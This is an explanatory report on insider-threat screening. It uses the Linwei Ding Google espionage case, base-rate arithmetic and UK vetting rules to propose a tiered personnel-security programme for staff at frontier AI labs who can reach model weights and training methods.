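The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The pages covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

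The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is more precise, but it contains the prosecutors' allegations, and the jury could convict without accepting every detail. It dates the first upload to 21 May 2022, three years and eight days after Ding started work. Emails from Rongshu's chief executive begin on 13 June and refer to an offer he had already made. It is unclear whether the offer or the theft came first, so a researcher could reasonably classify Ding as either self-initiated or tempted by an outsider. Other cases behind the percentages may be just as hard to classify.

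#### How Google noticed

The indictment also gives this account of the discovery. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google detected it. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier, or either Chinese company.

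Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google suspended his access and searched his past network activity only after learning this. The search found the uploads, 19 months after they had begun. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

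Google restricted these secrets to staff whose work required them, which included Ding. It had also been logging file transfers, but the logs did not help until someone had a reason to read them. According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after his interview with the investigator. If Google had searched his history thoroughly on 8 December, it might have stopped him.

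#### Which checks could have warned Google

Google hired Ding in California, where BPSS and British clearances do not apply, but it is still useful to ask what each British check would have found in 2019.

| Check | Would it have raised a concern in 2019? |
|---|---|
| BPSS: identity | No. Nobody disputes who he was. |
| BPSS: right to work | No. The charges do not suggest that he worked unlawfully. |
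| BPSS: employment history | Probably not. The charges do not mention a false CV. |
| BPSS: criminal record | Probably not. The court papers and press reports mention no earlier conviction. |
| Clearance: finances | Probably not. A credit report shows debts, and his apparent motive was a better job and then a company of his own. |
| Clearance: interview | Perhaps, but mainly about ties to China that many honest engineers share. |

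BPSS lists conflicts of interest from a second job as a reason for concern. But according to prosecutors, Ding's links with Rongshu and Zhisuan began in 2022 and 2023, so he could truthfully have said in 2019 that he had no such conflict.

Aftercare is the part of a clearance most likely to have helped Google catch Ding. Cleared staff must report changes in their lives, and someone at the employer is responsible for asking about them. According to the indictment, Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022. A security officer could have asked what he was doing there, though he could have lied, as he did to the investigator. A formal review would have come too late, because it takes place after seven years for Developed Vetting (DV) or ten for a Security Check (SC), and Ding left after less than five.

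KnowBe4's false-identity hire differed from the Ding case because a better identity check would probably have exposed the man before he started. An employer that studied only one of these cases might draw the wrong lesson, either dismissing screening as useless after Ding or spending too much of its security budget on identity checks after KnowBe4.

A later employer may also learn little about a case like Ding's from a criminal record check. If a court in England had imposed the same prison term, the conviction would become spent 12 months after the sentence ended. By 2029, a company hiring someone with that conviction to work on AI chips would normally receive a clean Basic certificate.

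### Why most flags would be wrong

Malicious insider activity is "relatively rare", according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*. This rarity makes hostile recruits very hard to pick out, even with a fairly good check.

Suppose an employer makes 1,000 hires, of whom 2 intend to steal. Its checks raise a concern about 10% of hostile recruits and 5% of everyone else. All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows the true ones. The 5% would cover things like an unexplained gap or a referee who never replies. On average:

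- Hostile recruits flagged: 10% of 2 = 0.2
- Other recruits flagged: 5% of 998 = 49.9
- Share of flags that are correct: 0.2 ÷ 50.1 = about 0.4%

In every 5,000 hires, the employer would catch one hostile recruit and flag about 250 harmless people. It would turn those people away too if it rejected everyone it flagged.

An employer would learn very little about hostile intent from a pass either. About 950 people would pass, including 1.8 of the 2 hostile recruits. The chance that a given recruit was hostile would fall from 2 in 1,000 before the checks to about 1.9 in 1,000 for someone who passed. An employer that gives a new engineer wider access because "she's been screened" is relying on that small drop as evidence that she isn't hostile.

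If the checks flagged every hostile recruit instead of 10% of them, the employer would catch both. But it would still flag the same 50 harmless people, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct, and it would still need some other way to tell which two of the 52 were hostile.

The harm from these false alarms depends on what the employer does next. Asking one polite question about an unexplained gap does almost no harm, even if the answer is innocent 249 times out of 250. If the employer automatically withdraws the offer instead, it loses good staff for very little extra security, and those rejected may mostly be migrants with patchy records. Employers therefore have a strong practical reason to give candidates a chance to explain.

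The calculation also covers only people who intend to steal. Screening also looks for forged degrees, invented jobs and undisclosed convictions for fraud, which are probably much more common than spies. It is much better at finding them, because an employer can confirm a degree with the university but has no record of a person's intentions to check. Right-to-work checks also protect the employer from a fine. An employer could reasonably pay for BPSS-style checks for these reasons alone.

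### People who never apply

The arithmetic leaves out people the checks discourage from applying. NPSA suggests stating clearly on the application form that screening will take place, partly because this can have "significant deterrent value". It also thinks interviews encourage applicants to be honest.

Deterrence could keep out more hostile people than the checks catch directly. Suppose 4 hostile people would have applied for the 1,000 posts, but 2 of them read the statement and gave up. Deterrence would then have kept out 2 people, ten times the 0.2 whom the checks flag on average. But I chose the figure of 2 arbitrarily, because people who never apply leave no trace and an employer can't count those it has deterred.

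Deterrence probably works best on opportunists. Someone with a forged degree who learns that an employer telephones universities can easily apply elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service would be more likely to send someone with a real degree and a clean record, or to approach an engineer who already works for the employer. The statement also does nothing to deter people who have no bad intentions when they read it, which describes most insiders according to the 2013 figures.

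Deterrence also weakens if staff learn that the checks are a formality. An employer that announces thorough screening but accepts scanned certificates without calling to verify them may still deter dishonest applicants for a while, but recruits can tell their friends how little was checked.

### Security after hiring

Ongoing personnel security covers the measures an employer takes after hiring to notice and manage changes in a person's circumstances or behaviour. The reason for it, according to NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance*, is that people's circumstances and attitudes change, either gradually or in response to events. NPSA also calls it cost-effective but gives no figures on that page.

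BPSS leaves most of the follow-up after the check to the employer. A pass has no expiry date, and nobody can withdraw it. The employer must tell staff to declare changes in their personal circumstances, such as a conviction, that could affect their role. If a concern arises, the employer can change the person's access, their post or, after a fair process, their employment.

#### Managers and colleagues

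A line manager is usually the first person able to notice that something about an employee has changed. The signs might include long unexplained absences, an unapproved outside job, or requests for files unrelated to the person's work. Each has ordinary explanations, and if a manager treats a divorce or a debt as evidence of spying, staff will soon stop mentioning such things. The manager should normally talk to the person first, then bring in security staff if the answers don't make sense.

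Good management may also prevent some cases. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* draws lessons from the case of David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin who was jailed in 2023 for passing information to Russia. It recommends paying attention to changes in people's lives and communicating regularly during serious disruption, to reduce the risk that staff become disaffected.

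However, managers who look only for angry people will probably miss most insiders. Carnegie Mellon recorded signs of disgruntlement in 51 of the insiders it studied, or 4.6%. Case files probably omit a lot of resentment, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most insiders would still have seemed reasonably content. Ding, for example, told Google that he had no plans to leave.

Colleagues see things that managers don't, and often keep quiet about them. Researchers at Carleton University found that programmes that rely on staff to report one another can have limited effect, according to WaterISAC's *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (2024). Their study's title includes the quotation "the pull to do nothing would be strong". The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought of it as a small favour. A rule against using another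 person's badge, with the reason explained, would have made the request easier to refuse and to report.

An employer can test whether its staff report approaches from outsiders. *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment in which psychologists at the American research organisation MITRE sent a series of three LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company. The messages, modelled on real ones, came from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, and each went further than the last. The psychologists then interviewed both people who had reported the messages and people who hadn't. A survey would have measured only what staff believed they would do. An employer copying the test should avoid punishing staff who fail it, because that would make them even less likely to report the next message.

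NPSA treats a new recruit's first 12 months as the time to establish these habits. An employer can also use probation to extend screening, by widening the recruit's access in stages and asking their manager at each stage whether anything has raised doubts.

#### Monitoring

Software that flags unusual file transfers has the same base-rate problem as screening. If it flags 1% of 1,000 staff each month, security staff must investigate about 120 alerts a year, nearly all of them about innocent transfers. But these alerts are much easier to resolve than doubts about someone's intentions, because the transfer has already happened and an investigator can open the file. British employers must have a lawful reason for monitoring, keep it proportionate and normally tell staff about it.

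Limiting access reduces how much an employer has to monitor. NPSA's *One Bad Apple?* (2015) recommends basing access to buildings and computer systems on a person's role, and encouraging simple habits such as locking screens and changing compromised passwords. These measures also protect against careless staff, whom pre-employment checks would not identify.

#### Repeating the checks

NPSA lists a change of role, promotion and a new contract as occasions for rescreening. The new checks may need less detail than the original ones. They must be proportionate, and the employer should not use them as part of an investigation or disciplinary case.

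None of these occasions would have prompted a new check on someone like Ding if he stayed in the same job, and repeating the four BPSS checks in 2023 would probably have found nothing. A fresh declaration of outside work and a search of company registers and conference programmes would have been more likely to find something. Ding's main uploads lasted less than a year, according to the indictment, so a lab that wants a chance of catching a theft in progress should ask staff in its most sensitive posts for a new declaration at least once a year.

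An annual form gives honest staff a regular occasion to mention a job offer or a new directorship before it becomes a problem, though it won't make a determined thief confess. It also makes a later lie easier to prove, because the employer no longer has to argue about whether the person knew they should have disclosed something.

#### When someone leaves

NPSA describes the point of exit as a significant stage for security and wants controls that cover the notice period and beyond. Closing accounts on the last day is too late if the person copied everything before resigning. As soon as someone with sensitive access gives notice, the employer should check the logs from at least the previous several months, and ideally longer. In Ding's case, searching only the previous six months would have found the December uploads but missed the main theft, which had ended in the spring.

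The employer also has to decide what access the person needs during the notice period. Ding gave ten days' notice, but an engineer in Britain may have to give three months. Someone handing over a project needs its files but probably not the design documents for three others. Employers should apply the same procedure to everyone in comparable posts. Otherwise they may search only the people they already distrust, and a leaver with a foreign name could fairly ask why the company had singled her out.

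## Applying the model at a frontier AI lab

Linwei Ding took design documents from Google. A frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, also has other secrets, some of which are much easier for one person to steal than others. How closely the lab should screen a recruit depends on which secrets the job gives access to.

### What a lab has to protect

The model weights are the most obvious target. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. A thief who copies them gets the product of all the organisation's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and can misuse the model with almost no restraint.

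Weights are files, so a lab can keep them on a few servers and watch who opens them. Training methods are harder to contain. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can give one away in a short conversation. The methods are also valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

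Labs also have unreleased models. These are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security. An employee who tests whether such a model can help make a biological weapon may see dangerous answers without ever accessing the weights.

### Where the researchers come from

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites figures from the research group MacroPolo, in which 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Company-level figures are not public.

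The numbers are for leading researchers, mostly in America, so they may not apply to a London office. Someone with a Chinese degree also isn't necessarily a Chinese national. If the 70% figure held for a group of 250 researchers, 175 would have been born or educated outside the country. A lab should therefore plan its checks around foreign records from the start.

### What the labs have disclosed

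Most of the public information concerns OpenAI. In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting", in which only staff formally admitted to a project can see or discuss it. The company had also introduced fingerprint scans and was developing sensitive projects on offline systems.

Former staff have been more critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so they may be partly out of date. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and nation-states. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure work in August 2026.

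OpenAI also trains staff to recognise approaches from outsiders. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes one scenario from the training, in which a friendly stranger with a child at a playground turns out to be a spy. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by NDTV, he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for a new AI company. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he is charged under a recording law, not with stealing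 trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

If the contact began after Alfozan joined, no pre-employment check could have found it. A yearly question about job offers and foreign contacts might have revealed it, if he had answered honestly.

Outsiders can learn something about training and access from these accounts, but not whether a lab telephones referees, obtains foreign police certificates or ever repeats its checks. Labs may well do all three without advertising it. Their overall security is also hard to judge from outside. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, could only give a personal estimate of where labs stand on RAND's scale, because nobody has publicly stated their positions.

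### A proposed standard for labs

The most detailed public plan for screening lab staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, proposes assigning every post one of five sensitivity levels. It acknowledges security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but states that this does not imply endorsement.

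Every recruit would complete a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for vetting. At the top two levels, the employer would also interview the person and their referees. From the third level up, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they would also have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would face restrictions after leaving. The employer would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

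In Britain, a lab would struggle to justify under data protection law why a sales assistant has to complete a form designed for vetting. It would also have to remove any question about spent convictions. The rescreening intervals look odd too. In a lab with 700 people at the lowest level and 50 at the highest, security staff would rescreen about 467 people at the lowest level and 46 at the highest each year, so most of the work would go on people who can do the least damage.

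### Sorting 1,000 people by access

Suppose a London lab has 1,000 staff: 700 in general posts, 250 researchers and 50 people with direct access to the weights. It has no government contract, so it cannot sponsor clearances. The programme below combines BPSS, parts of BS 7858 and NPSA's high level, and the SL5 draft's post-hiring obligations.

| | General posts (700) | Researchers (250) | Access to weights (50) |
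|---|---|---|---|
| What they can reach | Office systems and released products | Training code, results and unreleased models | The weights, or the controls that protect them |
| Checks | The four BPSS checks | BPSS checks extended to five years, degrees confirmed, publications searched | Also line managers' references, a financial search and an identity check in person |
| Foreign ties | Other jobs and business interests | Also foreign funding, titles, scholarships and obligations | Also an interview about the answers |
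| After hiring | Report changes; new checks on moving to a more sensitive post | Also a yearly declaration, a new Basic certificate every three years and logs of model use | Also a Basic certificate every year, notice of travel and a two-person rule for moving weights |
| If records never arrive | Accept other evidence; HR decides | Limited access until a fixed date; HR, security and the manager then decide | No access to weights unless a senior person outside the project approves it |

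The lab should group people by what they can access, regardless of job title. An administrator who can add a name to the access list for the weights belongs in the group of 50, even if he never opens the files. Just Security would also put people who can disable a model's safeguards in the most sensitive group. Contractors belong in the group that matches their access.

#### General posts

For most of the 700, screening is mainly meant to confirm that people are who they claim to be and are legally allowed to work. The lab still needs a reason for each check. It can probably justify a Basic certificate for someone in finance, but a self-declaration may be enough for someone who only greets visitors.

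Some general posts are more sensitive than they look. An executive's assistant may have no access to code but still hear training methods discussed in meetings, so the lab should screen the assistant as it screens researchers.

#### Researchers

The lab asks all 250 people, including the British ones, the questions on foreign ties. American arms export rules offer a partial model. According to Just Security, they let companies screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business links or continuing contact with their agents or nationals, but do not bar someone because of nationality alone.

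A British lab should copy this selectively. A question about contact with ordinary Chinese citizens would affect everyone with parents in China. Asking about foreign officials, employers and funders is more relevant and carries less legal risk.

Ordinary access logs record who opened which file. Just Security recommends that labs also log what staff type into internal models and what the models output, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. The lab should limit who can read these logs.

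#### People with access to weights

The lab could fill most of these posts with its own researchers, once managers have seen how they work for at least a year. A year of good conduct is better evidence of loyalty than a letter from a previous employer, though Ding's case shows that it isn't proof. The year also leaves time for slow foreign records to arrive.

The two-person rule matters more than the financial search, which would probably have missed Ding. Under this rule, one hostile employee can't move the weights without deceiving or recruiting a colleague.

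#### Missing records

Suppose Lin, the researcher from the earlier example, joins this lab and her Chinese police certificate never arrives. In a general post, HR could accept her other evidence and a signed statement, then give her normal access. As a researcher, she would start on published work. After a review at 12 weeks, the lab could admit her to one sensitive project at a time. She could not work on the weights unless a senior person outside the team accepted the risk in writing. A clean Chinese certificate would be weak evidence against spying, so refusing her permanently for lack of one would be hard to defend.

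### Cost and delay

The only fixed price in most of these checks is £21.50 for a Basic certificate. The table also includes staff time, assuming 3, 8 and 25 hours per person in the three groups, at a cost to the lab of £40 an hour. The hours and hourly cost are guesses that a lab should replace with its own figures.

| Group | Certificates | Staff time | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
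| General posts (700) | £15,050 | £84,000 | £99,050 | about £142 |
| Researchers (250) | £5,375 | £80,000 | £85,375 | about £342 |
| Access to weights (50) | £1,075 | £50,000 | £51,075 | about £1,022 |
| All staff | £21,500 | £214,000 | £235,500 | about £236 |

Foreign police certificates, translations, degree checks and financial searches cost extra. Repeating the Basic certificates on the schedule above adds about £2,900 a year in fees. If the checks raised a concern about 5% of recruits, as assumed in the earlier base-rate example, someone would also have to resolve about 50 cases.

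These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but delay could cost far more. If each of the 50 people with access to weights had to wait the full 12 weeks that BS 7858 allows for five-year screening, the lab would lose 600 weeks of their work on the weights, or about 11.5 working years. If they all needed Developed Vetting (DV) and it took six months each, the lab would lose 25 years.

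In practice, the private checks would cause less delay than that, because many recruits have to serve a notice period anyway and others can do less sensitive work while they wait.

### Clearance in the civil nuclear industry

Private employers can usually get staff cleared only if they have a government or defence customer, but nuclear operators are an exception. Regulations from 2003 require them to ensure that specified staff pass an assessment under a process approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), explains that the operator completes the BPSS checks and then sponsors any clearance the post needs, with ONR as the vetting authority. The list of approved sponsors contains about 40 companies and sites, including EDF's power stations and Rolls-Royce SMR.

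The regulator also makes several decisions that a lab would have to make alone. ONR publishes the minimum clearance for each kind of access, and an operator can't drop a check it finds inconvenient. Operators refer BPSS cases to ONR when they lack the authority to decide them. If an operator wants an outside company to grant BPSS passes, ONR first assesses the arrangement, including which warning signs the company must refer back.

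If ONR refuses someone a BPSS pass, they receive written reasons and have 28 days to appeal. The employer learns of the refusal but usually not the reasons. This protects the applicant's privacy and lets ONR use information it would not want to give a company.

Foreign staff can work in the nuclear industry, but anyone without British citizenship gets the restriction "No access to 'UK Eyes Only'". A lab that made a similar rule for its own secrets would need a defence under discrimination law. A lab could more easily copy ONR's approach to missing police certificates. If the operator can't get one, or if asking for it could endanger the applicant or employer, the operator should consider a statutory declaration instead.

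The nuclear rules are also based on a secret government document, the Design Basis Threat, which sets out assumptions about the motives and abilities of possible insiders and outside attackers. To decide how much screening is enough, a lab would have to make its own assumptions, probably with less intelligence to go on. The guide is no evidence that the system stops insiders, because it contains instructions for inspectors and none of their findings.

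### Clearance at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, the UK government team that tests frontier models, recruits from the same pool as the labs. As a government employer, it applies BPSS to everyone. According to its *Careers* page in November 2026, it can hire almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but candidates for other posts must meet the civil service nationality rules. Only some roles need vetting beyond BPSS, and each advert gives the requirement.

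Where a role does need security clearance, the main obstacle is residence. A Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Security Check (SC) usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) usually requires at least ten. A researcher who arrives in January 2027 could therefore expect to qualify for SC in 2029 and for DV in 2037.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, an older advert, required clearance at the top of the scale. The post covered chemical and biological risks, and the person hired had to obtain DV and keep it to stay employed. The institute said it often encourages applicants of any nationality, but it restricted who could apply for this post.

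The institute is a closer comparison than a nuclear site because, like a lab, it needs scarce AI researchers. It has kept most technical recruitment open by attaching vetting to particular roles. A lab could do the same with its 50 posts that have access to model weights. But if half the people it wanted for those posts had moved to Britain within the past ten years, a DV requirement would usually rule out 25 of them.

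### RAND's security levels

In the 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five cumulative security levels according to the attackers a lab could probably withstand. RAND's July 2026 follow-up kept the definitions and added measures for protecting training methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main staff measures added for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
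| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Screening of new staff, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | Reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

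Holidays are compulsory because a dishonest employee may have to be present to keep a scheme hidden. The claim for level 5 is also deliberately cautious, in that such a system could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop those operations.

The programme for 1,000 people includes level 3's screening of new staff and, for the group near the weights, a mild version of level 4's travel rules. It has no spot checks, and its logs of model use cover only part of level 3's monitoring, so the lab would have to add to the programme even to match level 3. The programme would fall well short of level 5, though RAND does not argue that every lab should reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level requires and leave the lab to decide whether its secrets justify the cost.

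The 2026 report draws on worksheets, interviews and a workshop with about 20 specialists, only one of whom was an AI researcher. The specialists agreed that insiders and human spying were primary risks. They disagreed about measures that would disrupt research, though mostly not over the facts. Some wanted strong security despite the expense, while others stressed the expense but did not deny the threat.

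### The case for relying on access limits

Some people would keep the checks light and put most of the effort into controlling what staff can access. OpenAI's tenting is an example, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call dividing up information the central principle for protecting training methods. Just Security holds that most employees need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. Both RAND and Just Security would add checks for the most sensitive posts, so they support this position only for the large majority of staff.

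Access limits work regardless of an insider's history. They restrain an honest recruit who later accepts a bribe as well as a spy with perfect references, and they treat British and foreign staff alike. A lab can also test these limits by asking a trusted employee to try to take a dummy file, but it has no comparable test of someone's loyalty.

However, access limits protect weights much better than ideas. Researchers often need to combine methods from several projects, and they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Internal AI tools can also undermine the limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with wide access may show people information they are not authorised to see.

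A lab must also be willing to keep its access limits when they slow work down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". City AM reported that tenting had frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed their collaboration. After the one-time screening decision, managers still face pressure every week to relax access rules.

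### The case for state vetting near the weights

The opposing view is that a private employer can't protect something a major intelligence service badly wants. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an American national programme to help labs reach level 5, RAND's highest security level, with personnel security as one of its five main areas of work. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" but leave open whether level 5 requires the government's help.

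Their standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Such an attacker could easily give a recruit a genuine degree, honest references and a clean police certificate. A lab has no way to discover the attacker's involvement, whereas a government might already know of the recruit's handler or the company that paid his fees. Only about 50 people would need the deeper check, which would limit the intrusion.

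In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The help it permits includes "assisting with personnel vetting", but it does not specify who would be vetted or what the companies would learn. It applies only to American agencies.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep its intelligence to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. ONR similarly tells an employer about a refusal but not the reasons for it. This approach would also ease a problem with a Californian law that lets candidates request a copy of some background reports, which an investigator looking for spies would not want to hand over.

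State vetting also has serious weaknesses. It can find only connections the state knows about, so a newly recruited agent might pass. It could also be slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that American hiring and clearance procedures are poorly suited to bringing outside AI experts into government quickly. The paper is about emergencies, but a lab filling a post in a fast-moving field would face a similar problem. In Britain, the residence rules would exclude many candidates before anyone assessed them.

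### The case that lost talent costs more

Critics of heavy screening argue that it can help the country it is meant to guard against. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's drive to recruit AI talent had benefited from American policies that repelled foreigners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that a scientist denied a government research grant because of her affiliations still has her idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile state.

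At a lab, the same reasoning would apply to a talented engineer who gives up after eight months of vetting and joins a competitor in Beijing. The lab loses her work to the competitor, which also gains whatever she already knew. Such a loss is also far more likely than a theft, because honest foreign researchers greatly outnumber spies.

Anthropic faced an extreme form of exclusion in June 2026. According to Just Security, on 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode shows how much a lab depends on foreign staff and customers, but a licence rule covering every foreigner is very different from a background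 check on 50 people.

That distinction weakens much of the evidence for this position. Lohn and the Federation discuss policies that turned people away or refused them money. A yearly form and a few telephone calls to referees would probably drive away very few researchers. The argument is strongest against long waits, residence rules and suspicion of a whole nationality. In a separate study of seven American security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, RAND also warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

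### Facts that would settle the argument

The three positions differ partly because their supporters make different assumptions about things nobody outside has measured.

One open question is whether hostile recruits have connections that only a government could see. State vetting would add a lot if most do, but much less if foreign services mainly approach people after they have been hired. A government could help answer this by publishing how often it refuses clearance because of secret records rather than debts or lies on a form, though it would probably consider even that too revealing.

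Nobody knows how many hostile insiders the labs have, either. After Alfozan's arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt told Mint that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, was guessing. A lab would get a better estimate by searching its old logs thoroughly, but it would find only the thefts that left a trace.

The number of researchers lost to screening would be the easiest figure to collect. A lab could record how many candidates withdraw during the checks, how long each had waited and where they went. If hardly any withdraw in the first 12 weeks but a third have withdrawn by the sixth month, the lab would have good reason to keep its own checks and avoid a slower clearance.

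Small differences in these assumptions can reverse the answer. Suppose that losing the weights would cost £1 billion, and that state vetting for the 50 posts reduces the chance of a theft by one percentage point. The vetting would be worth £10 million. If the 25 years of lost access to the weights cost £300,000 each, the delay costs £7.5 million and vetting is worthwhile, as long as few good candidates go elsewhere. If vetting reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth £1 million and the lab would do better without it. All these figures are invented, and nobody has published evidence showing which reduction is closer to the truth.
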